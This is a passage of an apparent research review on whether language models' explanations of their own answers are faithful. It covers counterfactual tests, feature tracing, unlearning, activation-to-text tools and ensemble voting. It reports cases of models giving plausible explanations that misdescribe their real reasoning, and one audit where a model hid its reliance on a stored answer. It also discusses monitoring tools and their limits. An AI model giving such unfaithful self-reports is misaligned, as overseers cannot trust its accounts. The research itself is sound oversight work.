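*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that an outside observer can't get. The swap alone doesn't establish this. If a model strongly associates short tenure with leaving, that association will shape both its labels and what it writes about employees, even if the model doesn't examine its own workings.

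Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for privileged access more directly. They recorded how Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B reacted to edited prompts, then trained both models on each set of records to predict whether an edit would change the recorded model's behavior. If a model had private knowledge of itself, it should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. Neither model did. This weakens the case that self-knowledge causes the advantage in explanations, but it doesn't refute the advantage itself, because the test used yes-or-no predictions from small models.

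They also found a setting where the gain disappears. An investigating model searched responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, only one of 30 responses contained the error.

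Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own unexpected behaviors. Without special training, the models' explanations did not help any of the five predictor models, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After training on the investigators' findings, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they became confident and specific but were often wrong.

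Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from the earlier study's because the tasks differ, which is likely. The reasons that sound right are often the ones a model uses when it judges heart disease from a table of symptoms, but not when it misreads a function because of the parameter names. The positive result therefore gives least assurance about explanations of surprising errors, which are the ones a developer most needs to understand. Even on ordinary text, the gains may be smaller. On questions about social stereotypes, the earlier study found a normalised gain of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

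### The case against testing faithfulness this way

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper without experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026) argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. They give three reasons to doubt the explanations and three to doubt the tests. They leave out simulatability because they see the concept as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But simulatability tests also compare a model's labels on different inputs, so most of the objections, if sound, should apply to them too.

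Herrewijnen and colleagues adopt Sarkar's premise that models have no access to the process that produced their output. The results with swapped explanations fit this premise fairly well, since most of the gain doesn't require such access. But an explanation can predict a model's behavior even if the model lacks this access, so the premise doesn't show that explanations are uninformative.

Asking a model for an explanation can change its decision, which limits the results but doesn't invalidate them. In the 18-model study, the models explained every answer, sometimes before the label and sometimes after it. The gains were therefore measured on models that explain their answers, and may not hold for a model that normally returns only a label.

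The negative scores on Moral Machines support the claim that models can give coherent reasons that mislead. This risk is a reason to test explanations rather than an objection to the tests.

**The same model can answer the same input differently on different runs.** *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this variation by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. It is a bigger problem when testing a single pair, because one unlucky answer decides the result.

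**Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change the model's label.** When the researchers reworded the role in Qwen3-32B's instructions, for example from a doctor to an oncologist, the normalised gain stayed between 26% and 30%. They didn't vary the punctuation, so this only partly addresses the problem. But such sensitivity makes labels harder to predict, so it should lower the gain and can't easily explain a positive one.

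**Deleting or altering parts of the input is unreliable.** Causes interact, edited text can look unnatural, and a model may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. This is the best of the six arguments against deletion and insertion tests. It applies less to related inputs drawn from real data, where nothing is missing and two features can change together. However, the model may have seen real data in training. In four explanations, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the diabetes questions came from a well-known dataset.

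Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. An explanation might put a technical analysis into plain language, give a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis, or bring several viewpoints into a group's discussion. They suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, calibration, time and workload with and without explanations. Such experiments should measure performance as well as opinions, because the 28 volunteers' confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

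The proposal can't replace faithfulness tests, and Herrewijnen and colleagues don't intend it to. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If so, someone still has to find out which explanations are faithful, and a better test must control for the problems that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise.

The quoted condition is also too strict for some uses. A developer can safely act on the seed explanation for #5217 even if the model chose the label based on the title, because adding a seed fixes the test.

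### What an average says about one explanation

If explanations raise the number of correct guesses from 70 to 79 in 100, they might have corrected nine wrong guesses without making any right ones wrong, or corrected 20 and made 11 right ones wrong. In the second case, an explanation is quite likely to mislead someone who relies on it alone.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* counted how often all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. This happened in 5.8% of pairs for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the highest rate among the ten models listed. It calls these explanations highly misleading, which may overstate the problem because the count includes pairs that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

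Some of the cases are clear failures, though. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, killing four men in the car, rather than swerve and kill four women on a crossing. It explained that a car should generally keep its course rather than swerve into people. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, and nothing in either model's explanation would have led a reader to expect the switch.

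A model's stated confidence is a weak indicator of which explanations to trust. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points when its stated confidence was high and 8.9 points when it was medium. All the commercial models showed this pattern, but the smaller open models did not show it consistently. These figures are again averages.

An evaluator can also score explanations one at a time. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) counts written reasoning as actively helpful if a predictor that reads it guesses the model's answer to a related input correctly, while one that sees only the original answer doesn't. A single related input is weak evidence because the guess may be right by luck. For an explanation that matters, an evaluator can use 20 or more related inputs and run the model several times on each.

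Those inputs should vary the stated reason separately from other likely reasons, as with the seed and the title of issue #5217. If the seed and title always changed together, an explanation citing the seed could predict every label even if the model used only the title.

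## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation

An evaluator who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can look inside the model for signs of the title or the seed. Between reading a report and writing a label, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls activations. These activations provide evidence about the decision without relying on the model's own explanation.

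A model can represent a fact without using it, so reading its activations isn't enough to show that the fact affected its answer. Researchers test this by changing some of the activations partway through the computation and checking whether the answer changes. For issue #5217, an evaluator would find the activations that represent the missing seed, suppress them, and check whether "flaky" becomes "not flaky". This counterfactual test changes the model's internal computation but leaves the text of the report intact.

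### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates part of the model using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable idea. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others, leading to a particular answer.

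The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. The trace showed two paths running side by side:

- **Size:** features for adding numbers of roughly this size led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the trace. The trace of this longer conversation contained the same features as the trace of the sum alone, so the different prompt doesn't explain the mismatch.

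Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation resembles a seed explanation from a model that relied on the title, since both are right about the problem but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A simulatability test could easily miss this error, because a predictor who believed that the model carried the 1 would still predict its correct sums.

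The researchers tested whether these features affect the model's output by using a citation where the model had to supply the year. The journal's 36th volume appeared in 1995, and the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active there too. When they replaced it with the feature for adding numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Two medical answers

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a model answered a question about a medical case, a task closer to explaining a label. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

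Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote its answer, although the word was not in the prompt. The patient's pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder disorder. The diagnosis in the explanation had therefore helped to produce the answer.

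In a second case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. It explained that chest pain would change both the diagnosis and the urgency. The trace contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the acute coronary syndrome features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, so the trace neither confirmed nor refuted the explanation.

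### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The substitute never reproduces the model exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The trace of 36 + 59 is good evidence that the two paths contributed to the answer, but the part that the substitute misses could also have contributed.

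The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between word positions. It copies the original model's attention and treats it as fixed. For a flaky test, a trace might show that information from the title reached the label, but not why the model drew on the title rather than the code.

### Removing a stated reason from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, test written reasoning without having to interpret any features. If an evaluator deletes a sentence from the reasoning, the model may still know what the sentence said and use it. Their method tries to remove that knowledge from the weights:

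1. Ask a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning, and keep it only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Train a copy of the model briefly so that one of the sentences becomes less likely. Target only its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, so that the copy doesn't forget how to write reasoning, and penalize changes in how it handles sentences from other questions.
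4. Ask the copy for an answer without reasoning.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy for every sentence. If the answer changes for any of them, count the reasoning as faithful.

They also measure how much each sentence mattered:

effect of sentence *i* = p(answer | original model) − p(answer | copy that unlearned *i*)

The unlearning test was run on four small open models, using four sets of about 230 questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. An older test, which inserts a mistake into the written reasoning, changed 16% to 65%. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

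One set, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions and so most resembles a two-way label. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures:

| Model | Answer changed by unlearning | Answer changed by an inserted mistake | Unrelated answers changed, per sentence unlearned | Questions with a chance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.7% | 32.3% | 4.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0% | 48.3% | 3.1% | 23% |
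| Mistral 7B | 48.2% | 30.2% | 3.7% | 27% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22.2% | 49.7% | 1.8% | 14% |

The fourth column comes from a control in which each copy answered 20 other questions from the same set. Few of those answers changed, but the reasoning averaged 8.5 sentences, and the test counts it as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If the side effects of unlearning each sentence were independent, Llama 3 8B's answer would change by chance at least once on 31% of questions, the same share for which the test counted the reasoning as faithful.

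The true share is probably lower, because side effects tend to affect the same borderline questions repeatedly, and some of the other questions did depend on the unlearned fact. Even so, only the results for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are clearly above what chance might produce. Evaluators using this test should also have the model unlearn an equal number of sentences from unrelated reasoning and compare the two rates.

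An unchanged answer is hard to interpret too. The reasoning may be unfaithful, the model may have a second route to the same answer, or the unlearning may have failed. Phi-3 mini had the lowest rate on StrategyQA, where unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by only 19%, compared with 65% for Mistral 7B. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

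Tutek and colleagues have some evidence that their changes were more than superficial. When the altered model gave the same new answer with and without reasoning, they had GPT-4o mini compare the model's reasoning from before and after the change. The two versions supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases.

On a sample of 100 questions, people's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the measured effect of unlearning it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't limit unlearning to the sentences that look most important.

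Unlearning is better suited to testing general knowledge than facts about a particular case. For #5217, the model's weights may encode the rule that an unseeded generator gives different results on each run, and unlearning could test whether the label depends on that rule. But the report itself states that these two calls have no seed, so the evaluator has to edit the report to test whether the label depends on that fact.

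An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the test to reasoning that a planted-cue test had marked unfaithful, and argues that such reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. The omission still matters to an auditor who needs to know about the cue.

### Turning activations into text

Interpreting features takes expertise, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic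 explains that it uses this indirect approach because nobody knows what an activation encodes, which makes it impossible to grade the description directly.

The usual score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average. The tools for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

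These descriptions can reveal things a model's explanation leaves out. In one audit, a model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that it was relying on the stored answer, and a trace of its features confirmed this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) objects that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is right about what the activation *does*. Suppose a description says that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all that the second copy needs to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't make the reconstruction worse, and a false claim in similar words might score just as well.

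For #5217, suppose a description reads "circuits that differ between runs; the model is concluding from the missing seed that the test is flaky". Changing "from the missing seed" to "from the title" might barely affect the score, even though an auditor wants to know which of the two the model relied on.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection with an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Before the reconstruction training, the two copies normally learn from Claude's guesses about what the model is thinking. The experiment compared a normal tool with one that started from deliberately false guesses:

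| Starting guesses | Variance explained after training | Claims true of the input text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The normal tool's claims were 21% accurate before the reconstruction training, so the training improved the reconstruction but made the text less accurate. A likely reason is that both tools usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and much of the reconstruction score depends on that. This experiment used one small model and a reduced training set. Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate, with 64% of its claims about a text's general theme and 24% of its claims about details correct. But its reconstruction score is only 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to accuracy even when comparing tools.

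These figures concern claims about the input, which a reader can check against the text. Claims about what the model is doing with the input are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld argue that each one needs its own intervention test. An evaluator can edit the claim, have the second copy rebuild the activation from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim.

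Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that those other means are missing where the tool would be most valuable, such as in detecting a hidden objective. Someone checking a label is in a better position, because they can use a counterfactual test to check a description that mentions the title.

The J-lens, a simpler tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, avoids some of the problem because its output contains fewer claims. It reads out concepts that a model represents at its middle layers but doesn't describe what the model is doing with them, so the evaluator still has to find that out.

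*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely and toward safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. The team uses activation-to-text tools in monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey sees reason to keep developing these tools because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

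### Cost and access

There is little evidence on classification. The medical traces are individual cases, and Tutek and colleagues tested answers to general-knowledge questions. Cox and colleagues predicted labels from internal activity, and Brandl and Eberle compared highlights with attribution scores, but neither study checked free-text reasons against a trace. None of this work measures how often the reason a model gives for a label matches its internal computation across many cases.

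Internal checks also require much more than tests that change only the input:

| Check | Access needed | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the input | Permission to query the model | A few more queries |
| Unlearning | Weights, and hardware to train the model | A newly trained copy for every sentence |
| Tracing features | Weights, and a trained substitute | Expert analysis of the trace, then interventions |
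| Activation-to-text | Activations, and a tool trained for that model | Quick to read, but each important claim needs its own test |

Tutek and colleagues had to make the model unlearn about 2,000 sentences to cover 230 StrategyQA questions. Testing the title and the seed in #5217 takes three more queries, or a few dozen with repeated runs.

Outsiders usually can't get the weights of commercial models, so only the developer can run these checks on them. For open models, ready-made tools make the checks easier. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone convert activations to text in a browser for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although it reads only one layer of each. Results from an open model don't carry over to a commercial one, which may have reached the same label in another way.

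Internal checks are most useful when editing the input can't show which part of it the model used, as when the title and the missing seed are each enough to produce "flaky". A trace might show which one the model used on the original report, if that report is among the quarter of prompts where tracing works.

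## Combining several models or several runs

Tracing a model's computation is expensive, and most people who rely on explanations can't do it. Asking again is cheap. An evaluator who doubts one answer can put the same question to an ensemble, meaning several models or several runs of one model, and see what the answers have in common. The result depends on what the evaluator combines. Suppose that five models read issue #5217 and give these invented answers:

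| Model | Label | Symptom mentioned | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flaky | Results vary between runs | Missing seed |
| B | Flaky | Results vary between runs | Missing seed |
| C | Flaky | Results vary between runs | Check comes too early |
| D | Flaky | Results vary between runs | Leftovers from an earlier test |
| E | Not flaky | None | None |

A vote on the label gives "flaky" by four to one, and a vote on the stated cause gives the missing seed, with two votes out of four. If the evaluator instead merges the explanations by keeping only the claims that most of them contain, the result is "results vary between runs", which is the symptom explanation again.

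### The three procedures

Voting on the label is the simplest:

1. Give every model the same case, without showing it the others' answers.
2. Count the labels and keep the most common one.
3. Attach an explanation from one of the models that chose it.

The vote doesn't determine the explanation. In the example, the third step could give the missing seed, the timing fault or the leftovers as the explanation. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares models' ethical judgements with people's, reports that agreement on the label doesn't predict agreement on the reasons. In one case, people considered whether a driver's excuse affected the duty to pay a toll. The models gave the same label, but based it on the car being stolen.

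Voting on the stated cause takes more work because models word the same cause differently. *EvidenceRL* (2026) does it for medical diagnoses:

1. Sample ten answers from the model at a high temperature, so that they differ.
2. Take five diagnoses from each answer and pool them.
3. Group the diagnoses that have nearly the same meaning, using a language model's numerical representation of each name.
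4. Rank the groups by how many answers contain them, and break ties by how high those answers placed them.
5. For each of the top five groups, keep the longest paragraph of reasoning from an answer that ranked the diagnosis first or second.

The last step rewards length, which is a poor sign that an explanation is specific. The grouping is harder to get right. "The circuits have no fixed seed" and "the circuits are random" are close in meaning, but a developer can learn what to change only from the first. *DECK* (2026) lists matching paraphrased claims across samples as an open problem.

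Merging works on claims instead of whole explanations. The method comes from Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*:

1. Split each explanation into single claims.
2. Match the claims that mean the same thing, and record each one's support, which is the share of explanations that contain it.
3. Keep the claims with support above 0.5 and write them up as one explanation.

A majority threshold favors superficial claims. Almost every explanation of a flaky test includes the claim that its results vary, so that claim gets many votes, while votes for the cause are split among several candidates. An evaluator can reduce the problem by deleting restatements of the label and the symptom before counting votes, then running a swap test on the merged text.

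### What an agreed cause is worth

Suppose there are nine possible causes and two models that each identify the right one 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%. If the wrong answers are also spread evenly over the eight wrong causes, two wrong answers match one time in eight, which is 2% of all cases. The models therefore agree in 38% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time.

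In general, if each model is right with probability p, and two wrong models name the same cause with probability s,

share of agreed causes that are right = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²s)

The result depends heavily on s, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and four options per question, two wrong models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%. Here is what those rates would mean for the two models in the example:

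| How often two wrong models name the same cause | Cases in which the models agree | Agreed causes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (evenly spread) | 38.0% | 94.7% |
| 42.3% | 42.8% | 84.2% |
| 60% | 45.6% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 52.0% | 69.2% |

With a 60% rate, more than one in five agreed causes is wrong, compared with one in 19 if the models' errors were independent. The models also agree more often, so an evaluator who treated high agreement as a good sign would be misled. With nine possible causes, there are eight wrong answers, so the second collection is the closer match and 84% may be the better estimate. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies, so current models could well do worse.

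The last row is the case of two labels, where two wrong models always agree. At the same accuracy, agreement on a cause is therefore better evidence than agreement on "flaky or not flaky". Even if s is 60%, a cause that both models give is right 79% of the time, well above the 60% that either model achieves alone. When they disagree, at the same s, one of them is right 88% of the time, so a person who settles the disagreement will usually find the right cause among the two.

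### How independent are current models?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the models fail on unrelated cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested that assumption on judge models that picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

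Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three frontier models, this gives 3/2.12, or 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This number describes how far to trust an average of the votes, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. On the same pairs, the majority of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the majority of the ten small judges.

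If the errors of the two models in the example had a correlation of 0.56, both models would be wrong in 29% of cases instead of 16%, and both right in 49% instead of 36%. With s at 60%, the share of agreed causes that are right would fall from 79% to 74%. The correlation comes from a different task, so this calculation shows only the likely direction of the effect.

Judges from different providers still tend to make the same errors. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). The average between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak judges also add errors, and the mixed group did not do best on both datasets. On the second,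 about safety, its majority vote was the most accurate of any they compared, at 71.3%. On the first it reached 91.5%, below the three frontier models alone.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compressed the responses of 38 models in pairs, since two texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they compared this measure with the pairs' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When similarity was measured by the meaning of the responses instead, the two figures were nearly equal (0.141 and 0.139). The association with the compression measure was weak, with a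 rank correlation of −0.22 after controls, but it suggests that an evaluator shouldn't take varied-sounding answers as a sign of independent errors.

More voters can't remove errors that they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no answers in a model where a hidden score, partly common to all the voters, decides who errs. However many voters there are, the error rate of the majority stays above

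Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 0.6 and ρ at 0.5, an unlimited number of voters would reduce the error rate only from 40% to 36%.

A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best of them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%, so voting is reasonable for someone who has no labelled cases to identify the best model.

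Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. They infer that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't extract it. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

### Asking one model several times

Repeated runs of one model remove a different kind of error. Suppose the right answer is the missing seed, but a model names it in only four runs out of ten and names the timing fault in the other six. A single run has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote over 1,000 runs would almost certainly choose the timing fault. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that, as the number of runs increases, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of cases in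 which the model's most common answer is right. Voting helps if the wrong answers are scattered. If the other six runs had named six different causes, the seed would have won with 40% of the votes.

Models often give different answers when a prompt is repeated, even at temperature zero. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b label Java tests as flaky or not from their code alone. They ran every combination of model, prompt and dataset three times. The share of labels that differed between two runs ranged from zero to about a quarter.

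The labels varied most between runs for GPT-4o on a set of 8,574 tests, when the prompt asked it to think through possible problems first. Yet the three runs had nearly the same Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect labels. They scored 0.09, 0.08 and 0.08. Labels can therefore change between runs even when the overall score barely does, so evaluators need to compare the runs case by case.

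A vote over runs would make those labels steadier, but probably not much better. The best coefficient for any model and prompt was 0.27. To find out why, two reviewers examined 50 flaky tests and rated how likely a competent Java developer would be to recognize each as flaky from its code. Of their 100 ratings, 24 were "very unlikely". One test compared a counter, `Enums.iterations`, with an expected number. The developers fixed it by resetting the counter to zero at the end of the test. The counter rises as a side effect of a function whose code isn't part of the test, so a reader can't see the fault from the test alone.

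More votes cannot supply that function. These three models are no longer current, but a better model given the same text would also lack the function. Models that lack the decisive fact may also make the same likely guess. If timing is the usual cause of flakiness, five models could unanimously name timing as the cause without any evidence of it in the test. The remedy is to add the missing code and ask again. For #5217, the input includes the calls without a seed, so the voting models at least have the right evidence.

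Majority voting can also suppress a correct minority answer. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) diagnoses faults in wireless networks from recorded traffic. A single pass had a weighted F1 of 0.912. Majority voting over an ensemble lowered it to 0.842, because many of the answers were cautious verdicts such as "insufficient evidence" even when one had identified the fault. Choosing among the same kinds of answers by their evidence rather than by vote raised F1 to 0.957.

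### When one model reads another's reasoning

Some ensembles let their members read one another's explanations before answering. This raises agreement, but not necessarily accuracy. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took one model's reasoning, had another model delete any statement of the answer, and gave the rest to each of the five as if it were that model's own. They then counted how often pairs of models gave the same answer.

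On 100 medical calculations, shared reasoning raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. On a second task, working out the instruction behind a few examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. Accuracy on the medical questions averaged 40% at best, so at least a quarter of the pairs must have agreed on a wrong answer, even though the reasoning text no longer stated an answer. Bad reasoning also made better models less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning and 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

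Pal and colleagues also built an ensemble that writes a single line of reasoning:

1. Two generator models each propose three short continuations, of up to 15 tokens.
2. A third model, the evaluator, keeps the continuation that it finds least surprising, meaning the one to which it gives the highest average probability per token.
3. The generators continue from the extended text, until one of them signals the end or the text reaches its maximum length.

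The three versions of this ensemble averaged 38% to 40% accuracy on the medical questions, compared with 32% when models used their own reasoning. But copying GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning into every model gave 39%, so most of the improvement came from access to a good model's reasoning rather than from the ensemble. This is partly because the ensemble selects sentences that are predictable, and these can still be false.

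Fifteen researchers in computing and health care rated four sets of these explanations. They tended to prefer the sets that produced more agreement between models, and their ratings tracked agreement more closely than accuracy. Four sets are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the idea that an explanation can be plausible without being correct.

Training can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical task, agreement between five models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy went from 30% to 29%. Anyone who treats agreement as evidence should therefore collect each model's answer before showing it another model's.

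### Merging many explanations

Li argues for using a set of explanations because no single one holds everywhere. These explanations are general rules about a table of data, such as "a high balance raises the risk that a customer leaves when the customer is new". A similar rule for flaky tests might be that a test with an unseeded random generator is flaky. That rule fails for a test that shuffles a list and checks only that the length is unchanged.

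The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that predictions from the rule are nearly as good as the truth on the original data, so that the average losses differ by at most ε₀. Suppose also that in some region of cases the rule's average loss is higher than the truth's by at least δ. If new data takes a share λ of its cases from that region and the rest from the original mix, then

extra loss on the new data ≥ λδ − ε₀

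With δ at 0.5 and ε₀ at 0.01, moving a fifth of the data into the bad region lowers the average score by at least 0.09. The result is modest, since any imperfect rule does worse where its errors are more common, but it shows that a rule with a good average score can still do worse after a small change in the mix of cases.

A merged explanation is also a single explanation, so the theorem applies to it too. Li raises this objection and replies that the merged claims come from independent explanations, so the region where they all fail shrinks as the set grows. That reply depends on this independence, which the error studies call into question. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote every explanation in the set, with varied prompts and a random fifth of the columns hidden in each round. Hiding columns creates some variety, but a misconception that GPT-4o repeats in response to most of the prompts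 will pass the majority threshold.

The method, RashomonLLM, also revises each explanation before merging. One agent writes rules, a second uses them to predict outcomes, and a third rewrites the rules based on the errors. It predicted which bank customers would leave with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition on the same data. On simulated credit scores, where the true importance of each of four features was known, the explanations' ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the truth, compared with 0.71 for a standard attribution method.

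Most of the benefit seems to come from the revision. Without the agent that rewrites the rules, accuracy on the bank data fell to 83.8%, and with a single pass through the three agents it fell to 73.6%. The number of explanations mattered much less:

| Explanations merged | Accuracy on the bank data |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.8% |
| 20 | 92.0% |
| 50 | 92.1% |
| 100 | 92.1% |
| 200 | 92.0% |

The comparison starts at ten, so it doesn't show how a single well-revised explanation would do, but it does suggest that hundreds aren't needed. Li tested only tables of data, and uses "faithful" to mean close to the true relationships in the data, which is nearer to this report's "correct". The results are weak evidence about merging explanations of a single bug report, and they don't show whether the merged text gives a model's own reason.

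### Agreement as a warning light

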